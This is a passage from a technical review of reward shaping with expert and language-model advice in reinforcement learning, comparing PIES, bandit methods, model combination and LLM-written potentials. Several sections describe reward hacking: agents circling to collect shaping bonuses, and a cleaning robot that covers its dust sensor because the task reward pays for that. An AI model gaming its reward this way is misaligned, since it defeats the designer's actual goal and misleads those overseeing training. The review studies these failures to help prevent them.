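Belief reward shaping, which Marom and Rosman proposed in 2018, starts from prior beliefs about the rewards and gradually replaces them with what the agent observes. In a simple version, an expert believes that a move gives a reward of 5, and the designer gives this belief the weight of 10 observations. If the true reward is 0, the agent's estimate falls to 2.5 after 10 tries and about 0.45 after 100.

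Marom and Rosman showed, according to Bahrpeyma, that under suitable conditions Q-learning with these rewards is consistent with the optimal policy of the original task. The beliefs therefore do not have to come from a potential. Unlike potential-based shaping, however, the method can distort the task at first, and the distortion disappears only as data accumulate.

However, good advice loses influence along with bad advice. Bahrpeyma also warns that a wrong prior may not lose its influence quickly enough to help in a particular task. If an expert wrongly believes that a move is bad, the agent may rarely try it, so the belief hardly changes. The method addresses how long to rely on advice, but not which of five experts to rely on.

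### Advice in the form of rewards

People often find it easier to say which actions deserve a reward than to rate every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and two other researchers proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which was meant to turn any such reward into a safe one. The agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from the negative of the expert's rewards, and uses it as a potential that depends on the action as well as the state:

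F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, and each Φ is the agent's estimate at the time. The researchers claimed that the optimal policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero everywhere.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, proved this claim false in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The problem is easiest to see once the agent has finished learning Φ, when Φ(s, a) equals γ times the expected Φ of the next move, minus the expert's reward. Substituting this into the formula for F leaves, on average, just the expert's reward. The agent is therefore training on the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus, which is why the simulated bicycle rode in circles.

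In the earlier chain from A to B to the goal, with γ = 0.9, suppose an expert gives a reward of 3 for going back from B to A. Finishing from B is worth 10. Going back and forth forever yields 3 on every second step, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the agent does better by never finishing.

Behboudian and colleagues traced the error to the term for the difference between the shaped and true Q-values. This difference is the current value of Φ(s, a), but the 2015 proof used the starting value, which is right only for the first step. With an ordinary potential, the difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the choice. Here Φ varies between actions, so the agent has to add its current value back before comparing them. For the looping policy in the chain, Φ is −15.8 for going back and 0 for finishing. Adding these back gives corrected values of 0 and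 10, so the agent finishes.

They confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with the correction settled on the shortest route, while agents with the original method did not, even when the starting exploration rate was raised from 0.1 to 0.5. The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, which is probably why nobody had noticed the flaw.

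The correction removed the benefit of the advice as well as the harm. With an expert that rewarded moves towards the goal, corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that this happens because the Q-values still reflect older estimates of Φ, while the correction uses the newest. Suppose good advice has raised an action's Q-value by 1 so far, but Φ for that action has already fallen to −3. The corrected value is then 2 too low, so the agent avoids the action the expert recommended.

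Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The minus sign is there because Φ adds up the negative of the expert's rewards. After that, the agent is an ordinary learner, so the advice cannot affect the policy it finally settles on.

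Bad advice does damage for longer when C is larger. Suppose the agent in B already knows that finishing is worth 10 and going back is worth 8.1, and that the advice adds 15.8ξ to the value of going back. The agent keeps going back until ξ drops to about 0.12, which takes about 44 episodes if C is 50 and five if C is 5.

PIES found the shortest route on the small grid despite bad advice, and with good advice it sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. But on the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C for each expert and used the best, which was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who does not know which experts are good cannot choose C this way.

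### Judging advice by the return it brings

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with a test of the advice. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses whether to follow its own policy or the one learned from the expert's rewards. The paper treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The payoff here is the episode's return.

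Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average payoff stays the same, but the agent's policy improves with practice. Satsangi and Behboudian give an example with two options. One always pays 0.5 on average, and the other starts near 0 and improves by 0.01 each time the player picks it, up to 0.95. The improving option needs about 100 tries before its average passes 0.5. A player who picks the option with the better record, and tries the other one round in twenty, would need about 2,000 rounds to reach 100 tries. Their simulation lasted 1,000 rounds, and the player who relied on past averages stayed with the constant option.

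They propose three rules that allow for improvement:

- Lazy PIES follows the expert in half of the episodes until the expert's average return falls below that of the agent's own policy, and then drops the expert for good.
- Racing PIES also splits the episodes equally, but it extrapolates both learning curves and drops the expert only when the evidence against it is strong.
- UCB-PIES always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate of future returns.

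Lazy and Racing PIES never drop the agent's own policy, and Satsangi and Behboudian base their claim of policy invariance on this. UCB-PIES has no such rule, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

In one experiment, an agent on a 20-by-20 grid could earn a reward of 100 at a distant goal, but the expert led it to a nearer exit worth 5. The method that relied on past averages kept following the expert. Racing PIES and UCB-PIES both found the distant goal, although Racing PIES was slow to stop following the expert. When the advice pointed directly away from the goal, Lazy PIES stopped following it almost immediately. With good advice, all three PIES methods learned faster than an unadvised agent, including on a pole-balancing task with deep Q-learning. Only UCB-PIES was tested on the video game Pong, where it also learned faster.

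Each experiment had only one expert. The rules extend easily to more, but the episodes must then be split among more policies. With five experts and equal turns, the agent would follow its own policy in only one episode out of six until it started dropping experts.

Judging advice by results corrects one of model combination's main errors. A bandit test would not penalize an expert whose ratings are all too high by the same amount, because only the resulting behavior matters. But a bandit learns about one option per episode, from one return, whereas model combination scores every expert on every return.

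Hu et al. (2020) also use the task return, but they adjust the weight of the shaping reward continuously. The lower level of their two-level method trains the policy on the shaped reward. The upper level estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the policy's task return, then adjusts the weights to increase it. Bahrpeyma reports that in Hu et al.'s experiments, the method used helpful shaping rewards, ignored harmful ones and made some unhelpful ones useful.

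The weights can depend on the state, but policy invariance can then fail. In the chain, the bad expert's shaping reward for going back from B is 8.5. Suppose the weight is 1 in B and 0 in A, so the agent receives no penalty for returning to B. Starting from B, going back and forth is then worth about 45, compared with 14 for finishing. The upper level could detect this loop, since an agent that loops forever has a task return of zero, but the method does not prevent it.

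The upper level also takes a lot of computation, because it has to estimate how the weights affect a whole learning process. Bahrpeyma points out that random differences between training runs can hide this effect. A 2023 method called behavior alignment goes further and optimizes the reward function itself, starting from the designer's suggestions. Its developers found that potential-based shaping considerably harmed performance in some tasks, which is some reason to accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for checking results directly.

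### Selection by return and exact guarantees

Bahrpeyma (2026) found that no method in his review both selects its shaping rewards by measured return and preserves the optimal policy exactly. He classified 21 entries for methods that add a changing shaping reward to the task reward. Six had guarantees of exact preservation that he endorsed, and all six set the shaping reward from the agent's experience without optimizing its effect on performance. Another six adjusted the shaping reward by measured performance. Five of these, including Hu's, had no formal guarantee of preserving the optimal policy, and one had a convergence proof that did not establish exact preservation. The same pattern holds for Eureka, which does not use additive shaping but has a language model write complete reward functions and keeps those that perform best.

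Bahrpeyma observes this only in the papers he selected and does not claim that the combination is impossible. His explanation is that a search for whatever improves performance will not necessarily produce a shaping reward of the required form. He suggests restricting the search to potentials, since any potential is safe however the designer found it.

A bandit that chose among the experts' potentials would meet both conditions. It could pick one expert before each episode, use that expert's potential throughout, and judge the choice by the task return. If terminal states have zero potential, the fixed-potential theorem applies to each episode, just as it does when model combination changes its weights between episodes. However, switching experts could change the potential far more abruptly than a gradual change of weights, and the agent's old Q-values would be wrong by the same amount. Giving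 each expert a separate learner, as in the voting ensembles, would avoid this but require more computation.

### Evidence other than returns

Early returns mislead model combination because they depend on how badly the untrained agent plays. The method in *Contextual Policy Transfer* avoids this by scoring advisers on whether their models of the task predict the next state. If adviser i has weight aᵢ in the current state and its model gave probability Pᵢ to the next state, the network that sets the weights moves them towards

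pᵢ = Pᵢaᵢ / Σ Pⱼaⱼ.

The 2018 method uses the same formula to divide the credit for a return among experts. If two advisers have equal weights and assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the observed next state, their weights move towards 0.9 and 0.1. A poor action is as informative as a good one, because the models only have to predict the state that follows.

Gimelfarb and colleagues justify using this evidence by proving that small errors in a model cause limited errors in the values computed from it. The limit is rather loose for far-sighted agents. If rewards are at most 1 and the transition probabilities from each state are off by a total of 0.01, the limit on the error in a state's value is 0.9 when γ = 0.9, but 99 when γ = 0.99, almost as large as the highest possible return of 100. Accurate prediction also doesn't show that an adviser has the right goals, so the method assumes that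 all the tasks share the same goals.

The agent can either sometimes follow an adviser picked at random according to the weights, or receive shaping rewards from a potential equal to the probability that the weighted advisers would recommend an action. Shaping gave better results. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that if an agent follows advice too often, it may not see enough bad actions to learn to avoid them.

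In the shaping version, the potential depends on the action and changes over time, as in dynamic potential-based advice, so an agent that compares shaped values directly can pick the wrong action. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4.8, and the advisers recommend the better one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The shaped values are then 4.1 and 4.7, which puts the worse action first. Adding the potentials back restores the right order. Gimelfarb and colleagues cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but that theorem covers potentials of states, so the correction that Behboudian and colleagues derived is also needed. In the experiments, the final policies were about as good as those learned with the best single adviser, or better.

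Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, compare goals instead. They have records of several demonstrators, who may have pursued different rewards, and describe each demonstrator's reward function by a list of numbers. They then choose positive weights, adding up to one, that bring the weighted average of these lists as close as possible to the list for the new task, with a penalty for relying on uncertain estimates.

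Suppose each list has a single number, which is 0 for one demonstrator, 10 for another and 3 for the new task. Without the penalty, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the weighted average is exactly 3. Comparing this average with the target avoids the 2018 method's tendency to move nearly all the weight to whichever expert is closer to the target. If both estimates have a variance of 10, the penalty moves the weights slightly towards equality, to 0.67 and 0.33.

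This method trains the agent partly on the demonstrators' recorded steps instead of shaping the reward. The steps are drawn according to Gimelfarb and colleagues' weights, and their share of the training data shrinks over time. In a simulated supply chain with a factory and six warehouses, the demonstrators had worked under three different sets of transport costs. The new task resembled two of them, which received roughly equal weights. Mixing the records earned substantially more profit than using some of the demonstrators alone, though the averages came from only five runs.

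### Where model combination fits

The 2018 method would count as driven by experience under Bahrpeyma's definitions, because it uses returns to check forecasts and never tests whether an expert's advice raises returns. It is therefore not an exception to his finding, even though its weights depend on returns and its potentials preserve the optimal policy within each episode.

Bayesian model combination is attractive mainly because it needs only one learner, no trial episodes for individual experts and no second level of optimization. It makes most sense when the experts rate states on the same scale as the returns and the designer cannot do much extra training. If the scales are unknown, voting is a better fit. If the experts can only say which actions to reward, the bandit methods can use their advice directly. If the experts also supply models of the environment, predicting the next state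 gives less noisy evidence early in training.

These recommendations are based on how the methods work, because there is little direct evidence. Neither Behboudian and colleagues nor Satsangi and Behboudian compared their methods with model combination. The voting experiments used an agent that acted at random. The table includes ε-BMC, which applies the 2018 update to exploration.

| Method | What it weights | What sets the weights | What happens to the optimal policy |
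|---|---|---|---|
| Model combination (2018) | Experts' potentials | How well each forecasts returns | Unchanged in each episode if terminal potentials are zero |
| Voting ensembles | Learners' rankings of actions | Nothing, since votes are equal | Unchanged for every learner |
| Belief reward shaping | Prior beliefs against observed rewards | The amount of data | Recovered as the prior fades, under suitable conditions |
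| Dynamic potential-based advice | An expert's rewards, at full strength | Nothing | Can change, unless the agent adds the current potential back |
| PIES | Advice against the agent's own values | A fixed schedule | Recovered once the advice reaches zero weight |
| Lazy and Racing PIES | The expert's policy against the agent's own | Returns of whole episodes | Recovered, since the agent never drops its own policy |
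| Hu's two-level method | Shaping rewards | Their estimated effect on the task return | No guarantee |
| Contextual transfer | Advisers, separately in each state | How well each predicts the next state | Unchanged by shaping only with the correction for actions |
| Bayesian Experience Reuse | Demonstrators' records | Similarity of reward functions | Task reward unchanged, and use of the records fades |
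| ε-BMC | Greedy and uniform estimates of the return | Closeness to their own weighted average | Task reward unchanged |

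## How far can an agent rely on reward signals supplied by experts?

An agent can take potentials from unreliable experts without changing its goal, provided the task reward describes what the designer wants. If the task reward is wrong, the experts' potentials cannot correct it, however good the experts are and however the agent weights them. Experts' knowledge is also seldom in the form the method needs. Language models, now a common source of advice, tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

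### Turning knowledge into numbers

The 2018 experiments used formulas and value functions as potentials. Müller and Kudenko list other sources, including demonstrations, sequences of goals to reach in order, and formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "fetch the key before opening the door". Each source leaves gaps. A rule of thumb usually covers one feature of the state, as the pole-angle rule did. A value function from a solved task covers every state, but its values are for a different task. A demonstration covers only the states along one path, so someone still has to rate the others.

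Comparing two states is often easier than rating one, for both people and programs. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, point out that it is natural to judge that an agent has got further once it has found a clue, but much less natural to call its task "0.63 complete". They tested seven language and vision-language models on simulated household and science tasks. The models correctly identified which of two unfinished attempts had got further 92.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. They correctly placed an attempt on an ordered list of milestones 74.7% of the time, against 15% to 20% for guessing. Some of that drop is expected, since the second question has more possible answers.

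The ladder assigns each milestone a value between 0 and 1, but every state between two milestones gets the same potential. Zhao and colleagues also needed a successful expert attempt at each task to build that task's ladder. These values measure what the agent has achieved so far, whereas V* measures the return it can still expect. For example, an agent that has collected nine of ten objects and then destroyed the tenth has made a lot of progress but can no longer finish.

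Comparisons give the order of the states but not the distances between them. Suppose an expert correctly judges that B is nearer the goal than A. Potentials of 10 for A and 10.5 for B fit this judgement, but so do 10 and 20. With γ = 0.9, moving from A to B gives a shaping reward of −0.55 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the agent can be penalised for moving toward the goal even when the expert's comparison is correct.

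A common way to fill in the distances is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each state a score x and sets the probability that a judge prefers state i to state j at

exp(xᵢ) / (exp(xᵢ) + exp(xⱼ)).

If two states' scores differ by 1, the judge prefers the higher-scoring state 73% of the time. The difference therefore measures how consistently the judge prefers one state to the other, not how many steps or how much reward separates them.

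Mapping an expert's scores to a fixed range can cause problems for Bayesian model combination, which compares potentials with returns. Müller and Kudenko map their scores to the range from 0 to 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But their simulated robot earns 1 for every step that the object stays in its goal position, so returns can be far above 0.9. If a return is 50 and the standard deviation is 30, the evidence for an expert that forecasts 0.9 is only 1.05 times the evidence for one that forecasts zero, so model combination could hardly distinguish the first expert from one that gives no advice.

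### Models as judges of progress

In Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method, a robot arm first explores. A program then picks random pairs of camera images and sends them, with a short description of the goal, to a small vision-language model. The model describes the images' similarities and differences, then picks the one closer to the goal or states no preference. A neural network learns scores from these answers, which are used as the potential. The program repeats this throughout training in batches of 20 comparisons.

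To measure the model's accuracy, they took 100 images from each task and had it compare every image with every other, in both orders. Always picking the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% |
| Turn on the top burner | 70.2% |
| Flip the light switch | 60.4% |
| Press a button | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 54.7% |
| Open a door | 48.5% |
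| Open a drawer | 47.7% |

The first three tasks take place in a simulated kitchen and use a different model from the other four. In those four, the model chose whichever image came second at least 80% of the time.

Even with labels this poor, shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones on all seven tasks, though the gain was slight for the door and the drawer. For comparison, Müller and Kudenko added learned scores directly to the task reward instead of using them as a potential. This helped about as much on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks, where agents could settle on worse policies. Each result is an average of only five runs.

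Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program that had the correct answer and gave it with a set probability. They tested this only on the door task, with 20 runs per setting. More accurate labels led to faster learning. But even when every label was wrong, the agents eventually learned the task and did better than unshaped agents, so some of the benefit cannot come from knowledge in the labels. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may make agents explore more efficiently. It is unclear how much of the gain on the other tasks reflects the model's knowledge.

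Some comparisons between states have no correct answer. For example, the robot in one image may have lost its grip with the object close to its target, while in another the grip is firm but the object is farther away. Which state is better depends on whether grip or distance matters more, and a judge who must give each state a single number has to decide between them.

A language model can also write the potential as a program. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o divide robot tasks into stages and write a function that computes overall progress. The agents learned well when this function served as a potential. When they instead received the progress value itself as reward at each step, total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell. One likely reason is that an agent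 can stop at 90% progress and collect 0.9 on every step. With the same function as a potential and γ = 0.99, an agent that stops there receives a shaping reward of −0.009 per step.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave up policy invariance. They compute the shaping reward with the discount factor γ but discount later rewards by a smaller factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The potentials of intermediate states then cancel only partly. With γ close to 1 and ρ = 0.5, about half of the next state's potential stays in the total, so the agent gains by passing through highly rated states. This raised the success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points compared with training on final outcomes alone. That comparison does not establish whether giving up policy invariance helped, because only the shaped agents received feedback on individual steps.

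### A guarantee that depends on the subgoal

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* uses a language model to plan a list of subgoals, then score from 0 to 1 how close each state is to completing the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) for state s and subgoal g is this score multiplied by a constant c. The paper's central claim is that the optimal policy stays the same however wrong the scores are.

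The paper's shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the same subgoal g in both terms. If the agent completes g on arriving in s′, the next step subtracts the potential of s′ for the new subgoal, so the earlier γΦ(s′, g) never cancels.

Suppose an agent can leave a room at once for a reward of 1, or first pick up a key it does not need. The plan is to fetch the key and then leave. The score Φ is 1 when the agent reaches the key and 0 everywhere else, and it drops to 0 when the subgoal changes to leaving. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, leaving at once is worth 1. Fetching the key earns a shaping reward of 0.9, and leaving on the next step adds another 0.9 after discounting. The total is 1.8, so the best policy is now to fetch the key. Computing the shaping reward as γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), with the new subgoal g′ in the first term, removes the problem. The detour is then worth 0.9, as it is under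 the task reward.

The paper tests its claim on a three-state task with four potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards. The best policy stays the same each time. The subgoal never changes in this test, so the test could not have exposed the error. In some cases the final state also has a non-zero potential, which is unsafe in general but harmless with the values chosen.

The accompanying pilot did not test shaping. Scoring states would have taken about two language model calls per step, or weeks of computing on the available hardware, so the researchers set c to zero. They compared an ordinary agent with one that received only the subgoals, using three runs of 30,000 steps on a task where the agent must find a key and open a door. The ordinary agent succeeded in 28.1% of late episodes and the agent with subgoals in 9.3%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The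 agent with subgoals stayed on its first subgoal throughout because the language model's plans used phrases such as "move down to reach the wall", which the program that checked for completed subgoals did not recognize. The pilot therefore provides no evidence for or against using language models as sources of potentials.

### Rewards with no guarantee

Many systems let a language model write the shaping reward without requiring that it come from a potential. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, a description of each task and had it write a reward function, then trained agents for 3,000 episodes. In a second condition, the model could revise its function up to three times after short trial runs. The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over 10 runs.

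| Grid task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 by 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The shaping rewards helped greatly on tasks where unshaped agents almost never succeeded, but did harm on the two tasks where unshaped agents did better. One common fault was rewarding ordinary steps. In DoorKey, one function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, a reward of 0.02 on every step adds up to a discounted total of up to 2. Another common fault was misreading the task's interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

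Better instructions and stronger models removed many of these failures. When the prompt described the interface fully, the functions contained no interface errors. Claude Opus 5's first attempts then led to success rates of 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor. Revision raised both to 99.9%, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results cover only two grid tasks, whereas potential-based shaping is safe even in tasks nobody has tried.

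The revision step included an automatic warning for high reward with low success, which detects agents that walk in circles. The warning works only if the designer has a reliable measure of success. Simulated running tasks had no such measure, so the program recorded every run as a failure. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

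### Would several models be independent experts?

Since language models are cheap to consult, a designer could ask five of them for potentials and combine the answers. Averaging helps most when the experts' errors are independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* describes a simple alternative in which each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. That 2026 paper uses the correlation ρ between two models' errors to set the size of the shared part. Averaging N such models, each with error variance v, leaves a variance of

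v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not.

The closest measurements come from language models making rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 models and finds an average correlation of 0.83 between their errors. A few extreme questions inflate this figure, and more robust measures give about 0.65. At a correlation of 0.65, five models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above about 1.5. Choosing models from different developers may not help, since models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

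Multiple-choice tests show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so picking better models may make the experts less independent.

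None of these studies measured potentials, so their findings may not apply to judgements of progress. Model combination also has an advantage over voting, because the agent can use returns to learn which model forecasts better. But the combined potential always lies between the lowest and highest ratings, so adjusting the weights cannot correct an error that every model shares.

Methods that treat agreement as extra evidence are more easily misled when experts share errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates how reliable each human trainer is and combines their judgements by multiplying probabilities, which is correct if the trainers err independently. If a trainer is right 80% of the time, their approval of one of two actions makes the odds in its favor 4 to 1. Approval from five such trainers, judging independently, makes the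 odds 1,024 to 1. If the other four copied the first, the odds should still be 4 to 1.

### When the task reward is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the task reward is correct. If it contains a mistake, shaping preserves the mistake, and good advice from experts helps the agent exploit it sooner.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to clean a room and gives it a reward of 1 when a sensor detects no dust, at which point the episode ends. Cleaning takes three steps, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 it yields a return of 0.81. Covering the sensor takes one step and yields a return of 1, so it is the best policy under this task reward.

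An expert who sees the problem might try to steer the robot towards cleaning by assigning a potential of 0 to the start and 10 to each of the two cleaning stages. The first cleaning step then earns a shaping reward of 9, the second −1 and the third −10. After discounting, these are 9, −0.9 and −8.1, which add up to zero, so cleaning is still worth 0.81 and covering the sensor 1.

The expert also cannot give the covered-sensor state a very low potential, because covering the sensor ends the episode and terminal states must have a potential of zero. If the episode continued instead, later shaping rewards would cancel the penalty.

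An expert who supplies V* for the faulty reward assigns a value of 1 to the start and 0.9 to the first stage of cleaning. Including the task reward, the robot then earns 0 for covering the sensor but −0.19 as soon as it starts to clean, which is what the designer wanted it to do.

Weighting the experts by how well they forecast returns makes this worse. When the robot covers the sensor, it observes a return of 1 from the start. The expert who supplied V* forecast 1, and the expert who objected forecast 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the evidence favors the first expert by about 7 to 1. The objecting expert could keep their weight only by forecasting the faulty returns, which means giving the same numbers as someone who saw nothing wrong.

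Adding an expert's potential to the reward does not change how policies compare, however much the expert knows about the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior, shows that for agents that choose better actions more often, behavior determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping. No weighting of the experts' potentials can therefore make cleaning score higher than covering the sensor. A potential might keep the robot away from the sensor, but only until the robot has learned enough.

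The same limit applies when a designer wants to add a new aim. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to predict how much longer a language model's answer will be and suggests using the prediction as a potential. This could give earlier feedback about length, but it does not make short answers more valuable in themselves, so a designer who wants shorter answers has to put length into the task reward. Bahrpeyma accordingly separates shaping, which keeps the task reward as the standard of success, from methods that replace the task reward.

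### Preferences that define the goal

For many tasks, nobody can write down a trusted task reward. A program can check whether a simulated door is open, but not whether an answer to a medical question is clear and helpful. Developers of language models therefore often collect human comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them and train on its scores. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard objective as

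expected reward-model score − β × KL(trained model, reference model).

The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model.

The paper adds learned shaping on top of the reward model, which is an estimate of what people want. If that shaping were derived from a potential function, it would be guaranteed to preserve the policies that are optimal under the reward model alone, including any that are optimal only because the reward model is wrong.

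Müller and Kudenko's experiments show that the same kind of comparison can be used either as a potential or as part of the reward. A wrong label slows learning when used as a potential, but it can change what the agent ends up doing when it is part of the reward. A correct label, too, can change the goal only if it is part of the reward. If people watched videos of the cleaning robot and preferred the clean room to the covered sensor, a reward model could learn to score the clean room higher, and the robot would clean. Those two scores would have no effect as potentials, because both states end the episode.

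Comparisons of whole episodes show which outcome people want, information that potentials leave out. If two episodes start in the same state and both end with a potential of zero, any potential adds the same amount to both returns, so comparing them provides no information about the potential.

Potential-based shaping is safer when the designer can check the goal but not the experts' advice. With it, an incompetent or even hostile expert can waste training time, and possibly cause damage during training, but cannot change which policy is best. This protection is valuable when the experts are language models, because their mistakes are hard to predict and they may all be wrong at once.

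The protection blocks good corrections as well as bad ones. An expert who knows that the goal is wrong cannot express this in a potential, so the designer needs to get this information another way, for instance by having experts review recordings of the trained agent, and then change the task reward. The designer cannot detect the problem from returns, since the robot in the cleaning example gets its highest return by covering the sensor.
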